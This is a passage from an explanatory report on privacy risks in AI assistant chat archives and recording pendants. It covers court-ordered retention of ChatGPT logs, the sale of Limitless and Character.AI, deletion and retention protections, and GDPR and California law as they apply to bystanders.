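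OpenAI normally removed deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them for users of its free and ordinary paid plans, but not for enterprise and education customers. The affected users were not parties to the lawsuit, and Wang turned down a user who asked to intervene. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats after 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

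The dispute then moved to which conversations the publishers could see. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million conversations, after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected that nearly all the chats had nothing to do with the case, and proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang refused to change her order in December, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it on 5 January 2026. The judges thought that the small share of logs, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules protected users well enough.

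The 20 million sampled logs are a small part of the tens of billions that OpenAI held, but a person's chance of appearing in the sample rises with the number of conversations they have had. If OpenAI had 20 billion conversations and sampled them uniformly at random, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Someone with 1,000 conversations would then have about a 63% chance that at least one was included (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

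Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users under numbers instead of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The risk is much lower for the ChatGPT sample because only the publishers' lawyers and experts may study it, whereas AOL's data was open to everyone. No ChatGPT user is publicly known to have been identified through the lawsuit.

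Even so, the order caused one harm. For more than four months, OpenAI could not erase conversations that people had deleted expecting them to be gone within a month. OpenAI had fought the order, so users could not have avoided this by choosing a company that kept its promises. But chats that OpenAI had erased before May 2025 were out of reach, because a company can hand over only what it has.

### When the archive changes hands

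A company that users trust with their records may be sold to another company. After Meta bought Limitless in December 2025, owners of its recording pendant had to accept new terms and a new privacy policy to keep using it. Limitless let them export or delete their recordings and promised to support existing pendants for at least a year.

When Meta bought Limitless, customers in the European Union and Britain immediately lost the service and had to export their recordings before Limitless deleted them. The Rewind app stopped recording later that month, but its users' old recordings were on their own computers, so the sale did not give Meta those recordings. People whose voices the Limitless pendants had picked up had no accounts, so they could not delete the recordings themselves.

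Character.AI's bankruptcy gives users less say over their chats. The company runs chatbots that play characters and companions, and people often tell them things they would tell nobody else. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The chats were among the assets that could help pay its creditors. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of the chats in November.

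A buyer won Character.ai at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company states that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not yet approved the sale, and nobody could know how the new owner would treat the chats.

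American bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbade it to transfer personal information, it can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or after the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and considered whether the sale would break other laws. But many privacy policies allow a transfer if the business is sold, and the law then offers little protection.

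The genetic testing company 23andMe went through a similar process in 2025. More than two dozen states went to court over the sale of its customers' DNA data, and in July a non-profit led by the company's co-founder bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep its privacy policies. By June, about 1.9 million of its roughly 15 million customers had asked the company to delete their data. Most customers did not ask, but this is still far more requests than the studies of memory controls would suggest, so people will use a delete button when they have a reason and a deadline from the news.

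### Fears and recorded events

The Looki comments and Jawaid's survey focused on hackers, employers and governments. In the ChatGPT, Limitless and Character.AI cases, however, people lost control of their records through a court order or a sale.

Sometimes private information is exposed because users misunderstand a design. In the summer of 2025, private ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results and so, unlike those in the lawsuit, became public. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that made them discoverable, apparently without realising what this meant. Fast Company found about 4,500 of these chats, some about mental health or relationships. OpenAI removed the option to make chats discoverable.

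Public records, however, overrepresent harms that come up in lawsuits and bankruptcies. A husband who reads his wife's chats leaves no such record, and an employer who learns something from a worker's assistant has good reason to keep quiet. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such harms are rare, particularly as these archives are only a few years old.

### Comparing the protections

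Companies and users can reduce these risks by storing records on the user's own device, deleting them on request or after a short time, or limiting what the assistant may infer about a person. Each measure protects against only some threats.

| | Someone who gets into the user's device | Court order to the company | Sale of the company | Unwelcome conclusions in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage | Helps only if the archive is well locked | Helps | Helps | Doesn't help |
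| Short retention | Limits the loss | Helps unless the order comes first | Limits what the buyer gets | Helps if notes expire too |
| Deletion by the user | Helps for items the user finds | Helps unless the order comes first | Helps if it is complete before the sale | Helps if it reaches notes as well as chats |
| Limits on inference | Helps little | Helps little | Helps little | Helps |

Local storage is the best defence against orders and sales, as Rewind's users found, but it is hard to combine with the strongest assistants because they run on company servers. Even if the notes are stored on a laptop, the relevant ones must be sent to the server with each question. Yin and colleagues avoid this by also running the language models on the user's computer, which limits them to models small enough to fit.

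Short retention requires nothing of the user, which matters because so few people go back to delete what they have saved. But it can make the assistant less accurate if the company deletes the chats and keeps the notes made from them. The assistant would then have only the notes, which worked less well than the original words in tests, and Ruth could no longer check where "prefers vegetarian food" came from. A note should therefore expire no later than the conversation it came from, unless the user has confirmed it.

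Deletion works only if the company removes everything that can still affect an answer. After a full deletion in Jarin and colleagues' test, the five assistants still gave correct details in 20% of their answers to direct questions about life events, such as a promotion or a move. They revealed identifiers such as phone numbers much less often, but they had stored few of them. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require that deleted information no longer turn up in an assistant's answers or actions. This is a better standard than an empty list on a settings page because an outsider can test it.

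Limits on inference address the worry that Zhang's participants found hardest to deal with. Most existing filters look for numbers and names, so they miss a remark about a miscarriage. Rules about subjects, such as Claude's default on health and religion or the categories in FENCE, come closer to catching such remarks. But a rule about what an assistant may store doesn't prevent every inference, because an assistant that can still search old chats can work out someone's religion again while writing a reply, without saving the result.

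Combining short retention with limits on sensitive subjects would probably protect most users better than any single measure, because neither requires users to be vigilant. People at risk from someone in their own home also need a good lock on the device. None of these measures gives bystanders a say.

### What the law gives bystanders

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal or household activities, such as keeping a diary about one's sister, but using a camera may not qualify. In the *Ryneš* case of 2014, a Czech man had put a camera on his house after attacks on it, and it also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was not a purely personal activity because the camera covered public space, but added that protecting one's home and family could be a legal reason for filming. Someone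 who films strangers in the street all day with a wearable camera would probably also fall outside the exemption and need a legal reason.

The exemption covers Ruth when she types about her sister, but not the company that stores what she types. Her sister can ask the company what it holds about her and, in many circumstances, have it erased. But she would have to know that the note exists. The company would also have to find it in Ruth's account, where it may call her only "sister", and confirm that she is the person it describes. It would be hard to show her the note without revealing something about Ruth.

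In California, it is a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part, unless they could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. A person who wears a recording pendant to a private dinner therefore needs every guest to agree. The rule covers only the recording of conversations, so it doesn't stop a camera from taking silent pictures, or Ruth from telling her assistant afterwards what her sister said.

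California's consumer privacy law applies to large companies and treats the conclusions they draw about a person as personal information. Ruth's sister could use it to ask what a company has collected or inferred about her, including the note. But the right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request. The company learned about the sister from Ruth, so the sister has no clear right to have the note deleted.
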